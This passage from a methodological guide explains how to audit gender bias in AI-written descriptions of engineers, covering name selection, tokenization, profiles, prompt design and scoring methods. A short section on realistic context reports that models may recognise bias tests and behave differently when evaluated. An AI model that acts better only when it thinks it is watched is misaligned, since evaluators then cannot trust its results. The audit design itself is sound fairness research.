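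When the model has a full profile, gender gives it no reason to describe the engineer differently. The profile already states that the engineer traced the fault and cut the vibration by 30 per cent, and the name Helen adds nothing about how she did it. Names may carry statistical information, since men and women may differ on average in the work they do, but averages are useful for guessing what one doesn't know, and here the model has nothing to guess. If "cut" becomes "helped to cut" more often under female names, the text becomes less informative about Helen for a reason unrelated to her record.

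Selection and order are a harder case, because a profile doesn't determine which of two true facts should come first. Either choice is defensible in a single text, but nothing justifies basing it on the engineer's name when the request, reader and purpose of the text are the same.

The argument changes when the model has no profile and must invent a career, as when it is asked for a biography of "Helen, a mechanical engineer". Most of the test material in Wan and Chang's benchmark consists of such requests, with 5,400 short prompts built from templates that give a name, gender and race, and an occupation or department. If female engineers in the model's training text more often mentor, organise and assist, an invented Helen will probably do so too. Some people see no fault in that, because they think invented engineers should resemble real ones and a model that erased every difference between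 groups would describe a world that does not exist. Others answer that the user asked about one person and got a group average, and that training text reflects how people have written about women at least as much as what women have done. Repeating the pattern at scale would then give later models more of the same text to learn from.

Part of this dispute is about facts. Wan and Chang report larger gender gaps in agency in model-written texts than in human-written ones, which should not happen if models only mirror human writing. Their comparison is loose, because the human texts described different people and the reference letters on the "human" side also came from a model. The models they tested, such as GPT-3.5, are also old. Still, their result is a reason to check how far a model's invented engineers differ from real ones before accepting that the model merely mirrors the population.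 The rest of the dispute is about values, which a larger sample won't settle.

Real requests often fall in between, giving a few facts and leaving much open. The pump profile would be an example if it mentioned the 30 per cent fall in vibration but not the analysis, the tests or the colleague. A model that then credited the fall to Peter's "natural talent" in one version and Helen's "tireless dedication" in the other would be inventing a cause both times. For each name, an auditor should count such unsupported claims separately from the model's choices among the given facts. A model could invent claims equally often for both engineers and still invent different ones.

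## Choosing the names, the engineer profiles and the prompts

Peter and Helen would be a poor pair of names for a real audit. Helen was one of the most popular names for American girls a century ago and has since become much rarer, while Peter sounds less dated. If a model described Helen as patient and Peter as ambitious, the auditor could not tell whether the difference came from gender or apparent age. Any single pair has some problem of this kind, as a reviewer of the John and Jennifer replication objected. An auditor therefore needs many names and has to know what they suggest besides gender.

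### What first names carry besides gender

Joseph Kasof raised this problem with studies of human judges in 1993. Researchers had usually assumed that a pair of names such as John and Joan differed only in gender. Kasof examined the names in 230 published studies of sexism and fear of success, and compared the age, intellectual competence and attractiveness that the names suggested. The choice of names tended to favour the men on all three. In a sample of the sexism studies, those with less evenly matched names also tended to report larger effects, but only when the judges had little other information about the person. Some of the sexism these studies reported may therefore have been a reaction to the connotations of particular names. Audits of language models carry the same risk, which is greatest for a prompt such as "Describe Emily, an engineer", because it contains almost nothing except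 the name.

Johfre points out in *What Age Is in a Name?* that names also suggest class, ethnicity and country of origin. Kasof's remedy was a list of men's and women's names matched on several of these qualities. It is safer to match names on popularity, age, class and ethnicity, but not on perceived competence or warmth. In *Perceived Biological and Social Characteristics*, a study of 2,000 German first names, people rated what the bearer of each name was probably like. Most of the top names for intelligence and competence were male, and all of the top names for attractiveness and warmth were female. If a name sounds competent partly because it is a man's, pairing it with an equally competent-sounding woman's name removes part of the effect that the audit is meant to measure.

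Language models pose a difficulty that human judges do not, because they work with tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. The program that cuts text into tokens, called a tokenizer, may keep "Emily" whole and split "Emilee" into two pieces. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, checked almost half a million first names from Florida's voter register against 12 tokenizers. Among 7,469 fairly common names with clear demographic associations, 49.8 per cent of the male names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 25.7 per cent of the female names. After adjusting for popularity, length and ethnicity, the odds of being a single token were still 3.36 times as high for a male name.

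It is less clear that this affects what a model writes. Nayeem and Rafiei paired single-token names with names of two or three tokens, keeping gender, ethnicity, popularity and length similar within each pair. They then gave three small open models prompts on topics such as hiring, and measured how strongly the models' middle layers leaned towards favourable adjectives. In the hiring prompts, single-token names had an advantage of 0.072 on a scale where each adjective scores between −5 and 5. The size of the gap varied greatly between models, and by the final layer the hiring gap had reversed. Single-token names probably also appeared more often in the training data, which can't be checked in a voter register. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) had linked both a name's demographic associations and its number of tokens to how older models treat it.

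Matching the number of tokens within each pair takes little effort, so an auditor may as well do it. Using only single-token names would be a mistake, because it would skew the list heavily towards white names. In Nayeem and Rafiei's data, 64.8 per cent of white men's names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with only 12.1 per cent of Black women's names.

### How models represent the gender of a name

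A name-swap audit assumes that the model associates the names with a gender. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) tested this inside four small open models. Models represent each word in context as a long list of numbers. The researchers used nine pairs of gendered words, such as "she" and "he", to calculate the direction in which the two words in a pair typically differ. They then measured how far each of 470 first names lay along that direction.

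The positions matched actual name use fairly well. The larger the share of girls among American babies given a name, the further the name lay towards the female end, and the more likely the model was to answer "female" when asked directly about the name's gender. But a simple classifier that used just a name's position guessed its gender correctly only about 65 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the type of classifier.

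An and colleagues then put each name in a sentence that gave the person one of 28 occupations. Occupations with more women moved a name towards the female end, and those with more men moved it towards the male end. Clearly gendered names moved little in three of the four models, whereas ambiguous names moved a lot. So in an audit of engineers, "Taylor, an engineer" is probably closer to the male end than the female end because of the occupation.

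The association also affected the models' answers. When An and colleagues put different names into the same biographies and asked for the person's occupation, Llama-3.1-8B recognised pastors more often when they had male names and dietitians more often when they had female names. A name's position in the model's internal representations only partly predicted such errors, and sometimes suggested a bias that did not appear in the answers. Examining a model's internals can therefore help an auditor choose names, but it cannot replace reading the descriptions the model writes.

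### Building the name list

An auditor can start with the US Social Security Administration's yearly counts of boys and girls given each name, and use them to work out a name's gender, popularity and typical age. Voter registers that record ethnicity, such as Florida's, can show which ethnic groups use the name most. For engineers now aged roughly 25 to 45, the auditor might keep names that went to one sex at least 95 per cent of the time among babies born between 1981 and 2001. The auditor would then form pairs with similar popularity, peak decade, ethnicity and number of tokens, and draw the final pairs at random. The random draw prevents the auditor from choosing names that merely feel typical, and lets the analysis treat the names as a sample of men's and women's names in general.

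The choice of name list may matter less than one would fear. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) gave three models questions about health, pay and law from users whose names came from three published lists. The lists hardly overlapped, yet they changed the answers in almost the same way, with a correlation of about 0.99. However, the correlation between Black and white names was also about 0.99, so the lists may have agreed because adding any name changed the answers in much the same way.

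The list should include names from several ethnic groups, with equal numbers of men's and women's names in each, because the gender gap may differ between groups. In a study of ChatGPT users' names, OpenAI's researchers found that harmful gender stereotyping was highest for white-sounding names and lowest for Asian-sounding ones.

Surnames are easier to choose than first names. Goldberg gave John and Joan McKay the same surname, and an auditor can do the same within each pair, using several surnames across the whole list. The auditor also needs to check that no full name belongs to a famous person, since models react to those names too. The name Grace Hopper, for example, would bring in associations with the real Hopper's career.

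Neutral names such as Riley, Jordan, Avery, Quinn and Taylor let the auditor change the pronoun while keeping the name, but they don't supply a neutral midpoint. A profile with no name is a better baseline, although a model may still respond as if the engineer were a man. *Beyond Names* (Benedetto, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this from university course recommendations in Italian. It scored each set of recommendations for how far it leaned towards science and engineering, then measured the distance between the scores of different groups. Requests with no information about the student scored closer to those with masculine grammar (a distance of 0.36) than to those with feminine grammar (0.86).

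### Name, pronoun or label

An auditor can signal gender with a name alone, with a name and pronouns, or with a label such as "a female engineer". Tonneau and colleagues compared names, explicit labels and earlier conversations as signals of the user's gender. In eight of nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals led to opposite conclusions about which gender did better. Names never contradicted the majority verdict on gender, which is a reason to use them. Explicit labels may prompt a model to moderate its behaviour. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), most models' net bias (the share of decisions in favour of a group minus the share against it) was lower when the prompt used names than when it stated the group outright.

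Pronouns and grammar can have a large effect even without names. Benedetto and colleagues asked 11 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to recommend five degree courses. In Italian, an undecided student is "uno studente indeciso" if male and "una studentessa indecisa" if female. That change alone made the models recommend fewer science and engineering courses to women. The gap between the masculine and feminine scores was 1.20 without names and 1.73 when the prompt also contained a typical man's or woman's name, so grammar alone produced 69 per cent of the larger gap. On two other measures, the shares were 61 and 76 per cent.

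The prompts with names also had gendered grammar, and names without it might have produced a similar gap by themselves, so these percentages do not mean that names contribute only the remaining quarter or third. The grammatical cue was not especially subtle, since any Italian reader knows that a "studentessa" is a woman. Benedetto and colleagues also took their names from lists of the most popular names for newborns, although someone choosing a degree was born about 18 years earlier.

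English has no endings of this kind, but each "she" in a profile repeats the gender signal. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) had 14 models rate the likeability of six fictional employees, then swapped the names and pronouns, so that Dominic became Dominique and "he" became "she". The average rating was 4.22 out of 7 for the original versions and 4.21 for the swapped ones. That comparison can't reveal a general preference for either gender, because the six were half men and half women both before and after the swap, so a preference for women would have raised both averages equally. To detect such a preference, an auditor should compare all the male versions with all the female versions.

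Their other test avoids this problem by keeping one neutral name, Alex Wilson, and changing only the pronouns. Ratings averaged 5.39 with "he", 5.28 with "she" and 5.32 with "they", differences that could be due to chance. The test used only one profile and measured only likeability, so it doesn't show whether pronouns change how an engineer's skills are described.

The main test works best when the profile gives a name but no pronouns. A profile in note form, such as "Traced the vibration to the old housing", reads naturally without them. The model then has to choose a pronoun itself, which shows the auditor which gender it inferred. If some descriptions of an engineer with a woman's name use "he", the auditor should report how many but keep them in the analysis, since discarding them would mean selecting texts by something the model did after seeing the name. The prompt should also avoid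 pronouns, such as "their" in "Describe their skills".

### The engineer's name and the user's name

A chatbot may be given two names, that of the engineer it describes and that of the person asking. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Lakisha, who asks for a reference letter for Emily. An audit can replace "Emily" to test how the model describes men and women, or "Lakisha" to test how it serves different users, which the paper calls first-person fairness.

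Their study at OpenAI examined the effect of the user's name. ChatGPT can store this name and use it in later conversations, so the researchers could generate new responses to real first messages while changing only the name. A language model judged whether the difference between two responses reinforced a harmful stereotype, and its judgements about gender agreed well with those of human raters. Across random English prompts, it found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1 per cent of pairs. Rates were highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2 per cent and the other five models stayed below 1 per cent. The researchers detected no difference in answer quality between men's and women's names.

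OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 still lists a test of this type, a first-person fairness evaluation. A good result on it is weak evidence of how a model would describe Emily, because most of the users' requests did not ask for a description of a person and the test did not vary the names of people the users mentioned. But the higher rates for stories suggest that gender differences are more likely to appear in free writing than in responses to questions with one right answer.

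How the prompt presents the gendered person also affects the result. In the Italian study, the gap between masculine and feminine versions was 0.50 when students wrote about themselves and 0.57 when a parent wrote about a son or daughter, but 2.62 when the prompt cast the model as the student ("You are a student"). An audit of descriptions should therefore present the engineer as a third person, as a colleague or recruiter would. The auditor's own name could also skew the results. An audit run from an account that remembers the auditor tests only how the model describes engineers to that person. Each request should start a new conversation with memory and personal settings switched off.

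### Real and invented profiles

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used 801 real applications for teaching posts in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each, one for every combination of two genders and four ethnic groups, by replacing names, pronouns and other signs of the applicant's identity. They also asked the models to state each applicant's gender and ethnicity, and in most cases the answers matched the intended ones more than 90 per cent of the time. Any audit should include this check, in separate conversations so that the question can't influence the descriptions.

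Real documents are as untidy as real careers, but they also contain clues to the engineer's gender that are hard to remove. A women's college or a netball team would contradict the name Peter. Less obviously, men and women may write about themselves differently, so a woman's résumé under a man's name might mix signals of both genders.

Invented profiles avoid these clues and let the auditor control every fact, but they may be too neat or contain the auditor's own stereotypes. Many researchers now have a model write the first draft. Mahmud and colleagues used a model they were not testing, then revised the drafts by hand. A reasonable compromise for engineer profiles is to collect facts from real careers, remove anything that reveals the person's identity or gender, and rewrite the rest as notes in one plain style.

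The notes need equal amounts of technical and collaborative work, or their content will largely determine what the model emphasises. The pump engineer's profile has more about the analysis and tests than about training graduates, so most descriptions would probably open with the pump under any name. The two kinds of work also need equal detail. "Cut vibration by 30 per cent" should be paired with "trained 14 graduates, 12 of whom passed their licensing exam at the first attempt" rather than "good with people". The order of the facts should vary between comparisons, because a model may follow the order in the notes, but every name within a comparison must get the same order.

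The profiles should come from several branches of engineering and more than one level of seniority. A gap that appears only for software engineers is a different finding from one that appears for all engineers. Seniority matters because, in the experiments on people, the preference for men was concentrated among applicants with middling records. For the same reason, the records should be good but not outstanding. Half of the profiles might have a technical achievement as their strongest point and half a collaborative one, as the test for redefined merit requires.

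### Bare requests, full requests and paraphrases

A model has to invent a career when given the prompt "Describe Emily, an engineer", but it can choose from supplied facts if the prompt is "Describe Emily, using these notes". An audit can include both kinds of prompt but should never average the results from the two.

Free text suits the question best. A fixed format, such as "List three skills and give one sentence on each", produces answers that are easier to count, but it hides any difference in how many skills the model would have chosen to name for each engineer. Tonneau and colleagues, who allowed only a number or a yes or no, acknowledge that this leaves out tone and style of explanation. Free text needs a word limit, because with unlimited space a model might include every fact for both engineers, leaving no difference in selection to measure. An 80-word limit on a summary of about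 110 words of notes forces the model to leave something out.

Small changes of wording can create or remove a gap. Eloundou and colleagues found an example in a request for 5 simple projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT's mix of education and engineering projects differed between a man's and a woman's name, but became the same when the researchers changed "5" to "some". Gaebler and colleagues got a more stable result when they repeated their test with several paraphrases written by another model, as women still received moderately higher ratings than men. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models ranking applicants can be as sensitive to changes unrelated to gender as to changes of gender. An audit therefore needs several paraphrases to show whether a gap comes from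 the model or from the wording of one prompt.

### Realistic context and the recognition of tests

Changing the situation described in a prompt can affect the results more than paraphrasing the prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide whether to interview job applicants whose résumés differed only in signs of gender or ethnicity. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. In a simple version of the task, the models showed almost no bias. When they added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups. Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured women over men and Black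 applicants over white ones, and the gaps were generally smaller for gender than for ethnicity.

The details of the prompt interacted in ways that were hard to predict. Three leading models of the time developed ethnic gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included Meta's culture description and they answered only yes or no. The gaps vanished when the models had to explain their reasoning first, and returned when the prompt also demanded the top 10 per cent. Removing Meta's phrases about diversity made little difference. These results concern interview decisions by models from 2025, so they do not predict which way a current model's descriptions would lean. They do show that a model with no gap under a bare prompt may have one when a company deploys it.

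One possible explanation is that models recognise the simple version as a bias test and take extra care. Karvonen and Marks did not test this, though their simple prompts certainly made the subject obvious, with a short task, a name and a warning about discrimination. But the realistic prompts contained the same warning, so another possibility is that it had less influence in a longer text. The direction of the bias also does not fit the usual suspicion that models hide a prejudice against women when they think they are being tested.

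Reading a model's reasoning would not settle the question. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's gender or ethnicity changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. Test recognition is a concern for current models in general. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on models that reason about how someone will grade or reward them, and warns that not observing failures does not establish reliability. It does not report whether the model recognises bias tests in particular.

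An auditor can make the model less likely to recognize the test by leaving out any mention of gender or fairness and never showing it two versions of the same engineer. Ordinary users ask for short staff biographies every day, so such a request looks less like a test than a résumé with a warning attached. The auditor can check the prompts by showing them to the model in new conversations and asking what each is probably for. Asking this makes the model more likely to mention a test, so the useful figure is the difference between prompts in how often it does so, not the share itself. If the gender gap is smaller for the prompts that look most like tests, recognition is a plausible reason.

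### A sample design

One workable design uses 20 pairs of names (40 names in total), with five pairs from each of four ethnic groups. There are 16 profiles, one for each combination of four branches (mechanical, electrical, civil and software), two levels of seniority, and a strongest point that is either technical or collaborative. Each profile has four technical and four collaborative facts. The prompt asks for a description of no more than 80 words and has three paraphrases, each with the facts in a different order.

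All descriptions from the same profile and prompt that differ only in the name form a matched group. In the main test, each group has 100 descriptions, two for each name and 20 with no name.

| Part of the audit | Calculation | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 16 profiles × 3 prompts × 100 | 4,800 |
| Realistic context, such as a named company's staff page | 16 profiles × 1 prompt × 100 | 1,600 |
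| Bare request with no profile | 4 branches × 3 prompts × 100 | 1,200 |
| Neutral names with "he", "she" or no pronoun | 16 profiles × 1 prompt × 4 names × 3 versions × 5 runs | 960 |
| Total for one model | | 8,560 |

Using 40 names with two descriptions each shows more about how the model describes men and women than using four names with 20 each, although both give a matched group the same number of descriptions. The 20 descriptions with no name provide a baseline steady enough to compare with either gender, and they show how much the model's text varies when the request stays the same.

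The randomness setting, called temperature, should stay at the value ordinary users get. Turning it down to zero does not remove bias. In the Italian study, the gap in science recommendations shrank by about 26 per cent on average when the temperature rose from zero to 0.6. The auditor should send the requests in random order and record the exact version of the model, in case the developer updates it during the audit.

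The total of 8,560 descriptions per model is similar to the 6,570 requests made by Benedetto and colleagues, who ran 39 prompts without names ten times and 600 with names three times, each at three temperatures. It is far smaller than the 3.5 million prompts that An and colleagues gave each model, but their models only had to name an occupation. At up to 80 words each, the descriptions could come to nearly 700,000 words per model, far more than one person could carefully read and classify.

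## Counting and classifying the skills in the text

An auditor comparing thousands of descriptions needs a rule that reduces each one to a few numbers. Every such rule discards information, and a tone score discards the most. In *What's in a Name?*, Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues (2024) planned to compare the emotional tone of recommendation letters that ChatGPT wrote for men's and women's names. Nearly every letter scored 0.99, close to the maximum, so they dropped the measure. Since a model praises almost everyone, the auditor has to measure what it praises and how.

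### Word lists

The simplest method uses a word list, also called a dictionary, whose words have something in common. The score is the percentage of the text's words that are on the list. Psychologists often use the program Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which comes with more than 100 lists. If 8 words in an 80-word description are on its achievement list, the achievement score is 10 per cent.

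Pietraszkiewicz, Formanowicz and colleagues (2019) also built word lists for agentic and communal language in *The big two dictionaries*. Scores from these lists agreed with those from related LIWC lists and with people's own ratings, and had little or no relation to scores from unrelated lists. Advertisements for male-dominated jobs used more agentic than communal words, while the reverse was true for female-dominated jobs.

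A worked count shows how the method operates. Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, published nine short lists for studying recommendation letters. Their agentic list includes "confiden*" and "independen*", where the asterisk allows any ending. Their communal list includes "help", and a separate leadership list includes "led". Take this invented sentence of 20 words:

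> Helen led the support team, gives confident and independent advice, and is always ready to help colleagues with difficult repairs.

The agentic score is 10 per cent, from "confident" and "independent". The communal score is 5 per cent, from "help", and the leadership score is 5 per cent, from "led".

This kind of count fails on the phrase "led the support team." On these lists the phrase scores nothing for agentic or communal language, because "led" is on the leadership list and "support" is on none of them. If a longer communal list included "support" and "team," the phrase would score two communal words and one leadership word. A woman who ran a department would then seem mainly helpful, even though "support" is only the department's name. Word lists also don't track who did what, so "Helen joined a support team led by Peter" adds the same leadership point to Helen's description as if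 she had led the team herself.

Word counts can also mistake engineering terms for descriptions of character. Wan and colleagues' agentic list contains "force" and their communal list contains "sensitive" and "warm", so "measured the force on a sensitive valve" scores one agentic and one communal word without describing anyone's character. "Analy*" is on both their ability list and their masculine list, so every mention of finite element analysis makes a text look more masculine. If such words appear equally often under men's and women's names, they only add noise. But if the model mentions the analysis more often for Peter, the auditor will mistake a difference in which fact the model selected for a difference in style.

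Choosing the words for a list also takes judgement. Kaplan and colleagues took their communal list from a review of gender bias in letters, and it includes "conscientious", which describes careful work at least as much as warmth. LIWC's "clout" score is meant to reflect status, but its formula adds social words and subtracts negations and words such as "I". A sentence about training graduates could therefore raise an engineer's clout score without mentioning any authority.

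One strength of word lists is that they give the same sentence the same score whatever name it contains, so the scoring can't add bias based on the name.

### Finding the words that differ

An auditor can also start without a list and ask which words separate the two sets of texts. Wan and colleagues did this with the odds ratio, separately for nouns and for adjectives. For an adjective w:

odds ratio = (count of w ÷ count of all other adjectives, in men's texts) ÷ (count of w ÷ count of all other adjectives, in women's texts)

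A value of 1 means w is equally common in the men's and women's texts, and a value of 2 means its odds are twice as high in the men's. The output is a ranking of words from most typical of men to most typical of women.

The ends of that ranking tend to fill up with rare words. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) gives an example from US Senate speeches on abortion. The odds of a Republican using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which is informative about how the parties argued, but the ratio for "April" was even higher, at 7.4. A word that occurs only a few times can easily get a large ratio by chance, and a word that one side never uses gets an infinite one. Subtracting percentages instead puts very common words such as "to" and "the" at the top. Deleting common words in advance can remove important ones, such as "her" in a debate about abortion.

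Their solution has two parts. It adds a prior, which works like some extra imagined text in which every word appears at its usual rate, and then it divides each difference by its uncertainty. If w occurs a times among n adjectives in the men's texts and b times among m adjectives in the women's, then:

δ = ln[(a + α) ÷ (n + α₀ − a − α)] − ln[(b + α) ÷ (m + α₀ − b − α)]

z = δ ÷ √[1 ÷ (a + α) + 1 ÷ (b + α)]

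Here α₀ is the size of the imagined text, α is the number of times w occurs in it, and ln is the natural logarithm. A word equally common in both sets gets a δ of 0. The logarithm makes the scale symmetrical, so swapping the sets changes only the sign of δ.

Suppose each set contains 1,000 adjectives, and the prior is worth 100 adjectives, of which "analytical" makes up 2 and "visionary" 0.2.

| Adjective | Men's texts | Women's texts | Odds ratio | δ | z |
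|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| analytical | 30 | 15 | 2.03 | 0.65 | 2.15 |
| visionary | 4 | 1 | 4.01 | 1.26 | 1.21 |

"Visionary" is the stronger sign of a man's description by odds ratio but the weaker one by z-score, because it occurs just five times, too few to support much of a conclusion.

The imagined text, or prior, has to be based on existing text, and two 2025 papers that applied the method to language models used different sources. *Artificial Impressions* took usual word rates from a random sample of 10,000 chatbot prompts, and *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* took them from all the model-written stories it was comparing. An audit of engineers has a better source in the descriptions with no name, because they concern the same pumps and bridges but belong to neither of the sets being compared. A cruder way to handle zero counts is to add 1 to every count, as *Who Gets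 Which Message?* (2026) does.

Word comparison can reveal differences that nobody thought to put on a list, but it doesn't show where in the text a word appears or who gets the credit. The z-score also treats every word as independent evidence, although a hundred descriptions of one engineer will repeat the same phrases, so it overstates how certain a difference is.

### Labelling whole sentences

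A sentence classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to assign sentences to categories. Wan and Chang trained one to label sentences as agentic or communal for their benchmark, LABE. They took sentences from Wikipedia biographies and had GPT-3.5 rewrite each in two ways, one stressing achievement and the other service to others. Two people labelled the results, and the researchers removed ambiguous cases. They used most of the remaining 3,724 sentences to train BERT, a small language model that researchers often adapt to classify text.

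Every original sentence had both an agentic and a communal version, so the classifier had little chance to learn from these examples that sentences about women are communal. Wan and Chang score a description by subtracting the percentage of communal sentences from the percentage of agentic ones. A description with three agentic sentences and one communal sentence scores 75 − 25 = 50 points.

They rejected word matching because agency often comes from phrasing that no word list contains, as in their two biographies with no listed words. They also report that their classifier labelled 91.69 per cent of test sentences correctly, against 46.65 per cent for word matching. But 174 of the 373 test sentences, or 46.65 per cent, were communal, and all the scores they give for word matching are the ones a program would get by calling every sentence communal. Perhaps the program defaulted to "communal"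 when it found no listed word. The comparison shows that this particular set-up failed, but not how well a word list does when sentences contain listed words.

LABE's classifier may be less accurate on descriptions of engineers than on its own test sentences. An earlier classifier by Wan and colleagues was right about 90 per cent of the time on its own test sentences, but only 66.49 per cent of the time on LABE's. Both classifiers were trained on biographies that a model had rewritten to be clearly agentic or clearly communal. Real descriptions are less clear-cut, and LABE's classifier has no neutral category, so it must label even "Helen is a mechanical engineer" as agentic or communal. Before using it, an auditor should label a few hundred sentences from the audit by hand and measure the classifier's accuracy on them.

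A sentence's label can be accurate but too coarse. For example, "She led the redesign and thanked the technicians who tested it" describes both an achievement and a kindness but gets only one label.

### Checking claims against the profile

Unlike these methods, an entailment check can show whether a skill was in the profile or the model made it up. It uses a second model trained to take two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and classify whether the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither.

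Wan and colleagues used the biography they had given the model as the premise and each sentence of the finished letter as a hypothesis. They counted a sentence as invented if the biography did not support it. They then compared the style of the invented sentences with that of the whole letter, to see whether the inventions were more stereotyped. The whole letter includes the invented sentences, so comparing those with the supported sentences would have been a sharper test.

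If the pump engineer's profile is the premise, "cut the vibration by 30 per cent" would pass. "Manages a team of twelve" would fail because nothing in the profile supports it, and "has never worked with graduates" would contradict the profile.

An auditor who checks whole sentences against a profile would have to fail "A gifted engineer, Peter cut the vibration by 30 per cent" because of the word "gifted", although most of the sentence is true. Splitting sentences into single claims before the check avoids this. Stock phrases such as "I am pleased to recommend her" need a separate category, because no profile supports them but they don't invent a skill.

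A more basic limit is that the check passes any weaker version of a true claim. If Helen cut the vibration, it is also true that she helped to cut it, so the check misses the hedge. It also misses omissions, because a text that leaves out the analysis contains no false statement about it.

Running the check in the opposite direction finds omissions. The description becomes the premise, and each fact in the profile becomes a hypothesis. If the description does not support a fact, the model left that fact out. The sample design's main test has 4,800 descriptions and eight facts per profile, so it would require 38,400 checks, which a program can easily run.

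### A coding sheet

Measuring how a description presents a skill is more like reading than counting. In content analysis, the systematic study of texts, people called coders fill in the same form for every text, following written rules known as a codebook. The form for skill anchoring has one row per skill and columns for the place, cause, hedge and purpose the description gives it. Here is the form for the earlier descriptions of Peter (text A) and Helen (text B).

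| Skill | Text | Position | Cause given | Hedged | Purpose given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite element analysis | A | 1st | None | No | Finding the fault |
| | B | Absent | | | |
| Cutting the vibration | A | 2nd | Own analysis | No | A faster pump |
| | B | 3rd | Many tests and a colleague's check | Yes | Fewer repair visits |
| Training graduates | A | 3rd | None | No | None |
| | B | 1st | None | No | None |
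| Writing the guide | A | Absent | | | |
| | B | 2nd | None | No | Use by graduates |

Each cell can become a number, such as 1 for a hedge and 0 for no hedge. A skill absent from the text scores 0 in the main measure. Once a coder has marked the passage about each skill, a program can also count the words and concrete details in that passage.

The codebook needs rules for hard cases before coding begins. For example, "worked with colleagues to cut the vibration" might divide the credit or only describe the setting, and "contributed to" might not always be a hedge. Two careful coders could disagree about such phrases, and if they decide case by case, their decisions may drift towards the result they expect.

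With 8,560 descriptions to code, most auditors would give the codebook to a language model. The model should quote the words that support each mark. *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of how people and models judge literary style, required this of its model coders. A program can then confirm that the quoted words appear in the text, which catches invented evidence but not misread evidence.

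### Why the coder should not see the name

A coder who sees the engineer's name may use it to interpret an ambiguous phrase such as "led the redesign". The audit would then report a gender gap that came from the coding rather than the descriptions. Language models could make this mistake as easily as people, and a model that codes its own descriptions might apply the same stereotype in both writing and coding them.

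The remedy is to mask the texts before coding. A program replaces the name with "the engineer" and removes "he", "she", "Ms" and similar words. The coder also gets the texts in random order, with no sign of which belong together.

Masking the names makes the coder's remaining errors less harmful. Suppose 30 per cent of Helen's descriptions and 20 per cent of Peter's contain a hedge. The coder detects 80 per cent of these, but also wrongly marks a hedge in 10 per cent of the descriptions that have none. It reports hedges in 31 per cent of Helen's descriptions (0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 10) and 24 per cent of Peter's (0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 10), so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7. As long as the error rates are the same for both engineers, the errors can shrink a real gap but can't create one. If the coder sees the names, the error rates may differ, and a gap can appear between identical sets of texts.

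An auditor can measure the coder's own bias directly by inserting Peter's name in one copy of each of 200 masked texts and Helen's in another, then having the model code the copies separately. Because the wording is otherwise identical, any consistent difference in the marks comes from the coder. Asking the coder to guess the gender behind each masked text is a weaker test, since good guesses may only mean that the descriptions differ.

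In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) had 13 models write persuasive messages to a man or a woman, varying the gender of the recipient rather than of a person being described. GPT-4o then compared the messages in pairs on 19 categories, including agentic and communal language, using a scale from −3 to 3. When the researchers replaced words such as "man" and "woman" with neutral ones and repeated the scoring on one model's texts, the pattern of gaps across the categories hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.991 for personal messages and 0.987 for political arguments.

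The correlation is better evidence of which categories showed the largest gaps than of how large the gaps were, because it compares only the order of the categories. A judge that doubled every gap whenever it saw "woman" would still produce a perfect correlation. With a different judge, Qwen2.5-72B, the correlations fell to 0.852 and 0.814, so the choice of judge mattered more than the gendered words did. Human readers, who answered simpler questions, also found the messages to women warmer and those to men more agentic.

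A judge that sees two texts together can also favour whichever comes first. Pauli and colleagues scored each pair in both orders and took half the difference between the two scores. If a judge gives +1 to the first text both times, the result is (1 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0, so the preference for first place cancels out. If it gives +2 in one order and −2 in the other, it preferred the same text each time, and the result is (2 − (−2)) ÷ 2 = 2.

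Using a model to prepare the test materials carries a similar risk. In *Exposing the Unsaid*, Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) present a tool for comparing the many ways a model might continue a sentence. They use a helper model to sort the words because they consider fixed dictionaries too fragile for words whose meaning depends on context. The helper can also suggest names and terms to swap into a prompt. They warn that its biases might get into those lists, so the tool lets users edit them.

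### Agreement with human coders

Before a model codes everything, people need to code a sample so that the auditor can compare the two. The percentage of matching answers is a poor measure, because two coders who rarely mark a hedge will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

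A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose a person and a model each decide whether 100 descriptions hedge the redesign. Both answer yes for 20 and no for 60. Only the person answers yes for 10, and only the model does for the other 10. Observed agreement is 0.80. Each coder answers yes 30 per cent of the time, so by chance they would both say yes in 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of cases and both say no in 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, for a total chance agreement of 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.52.

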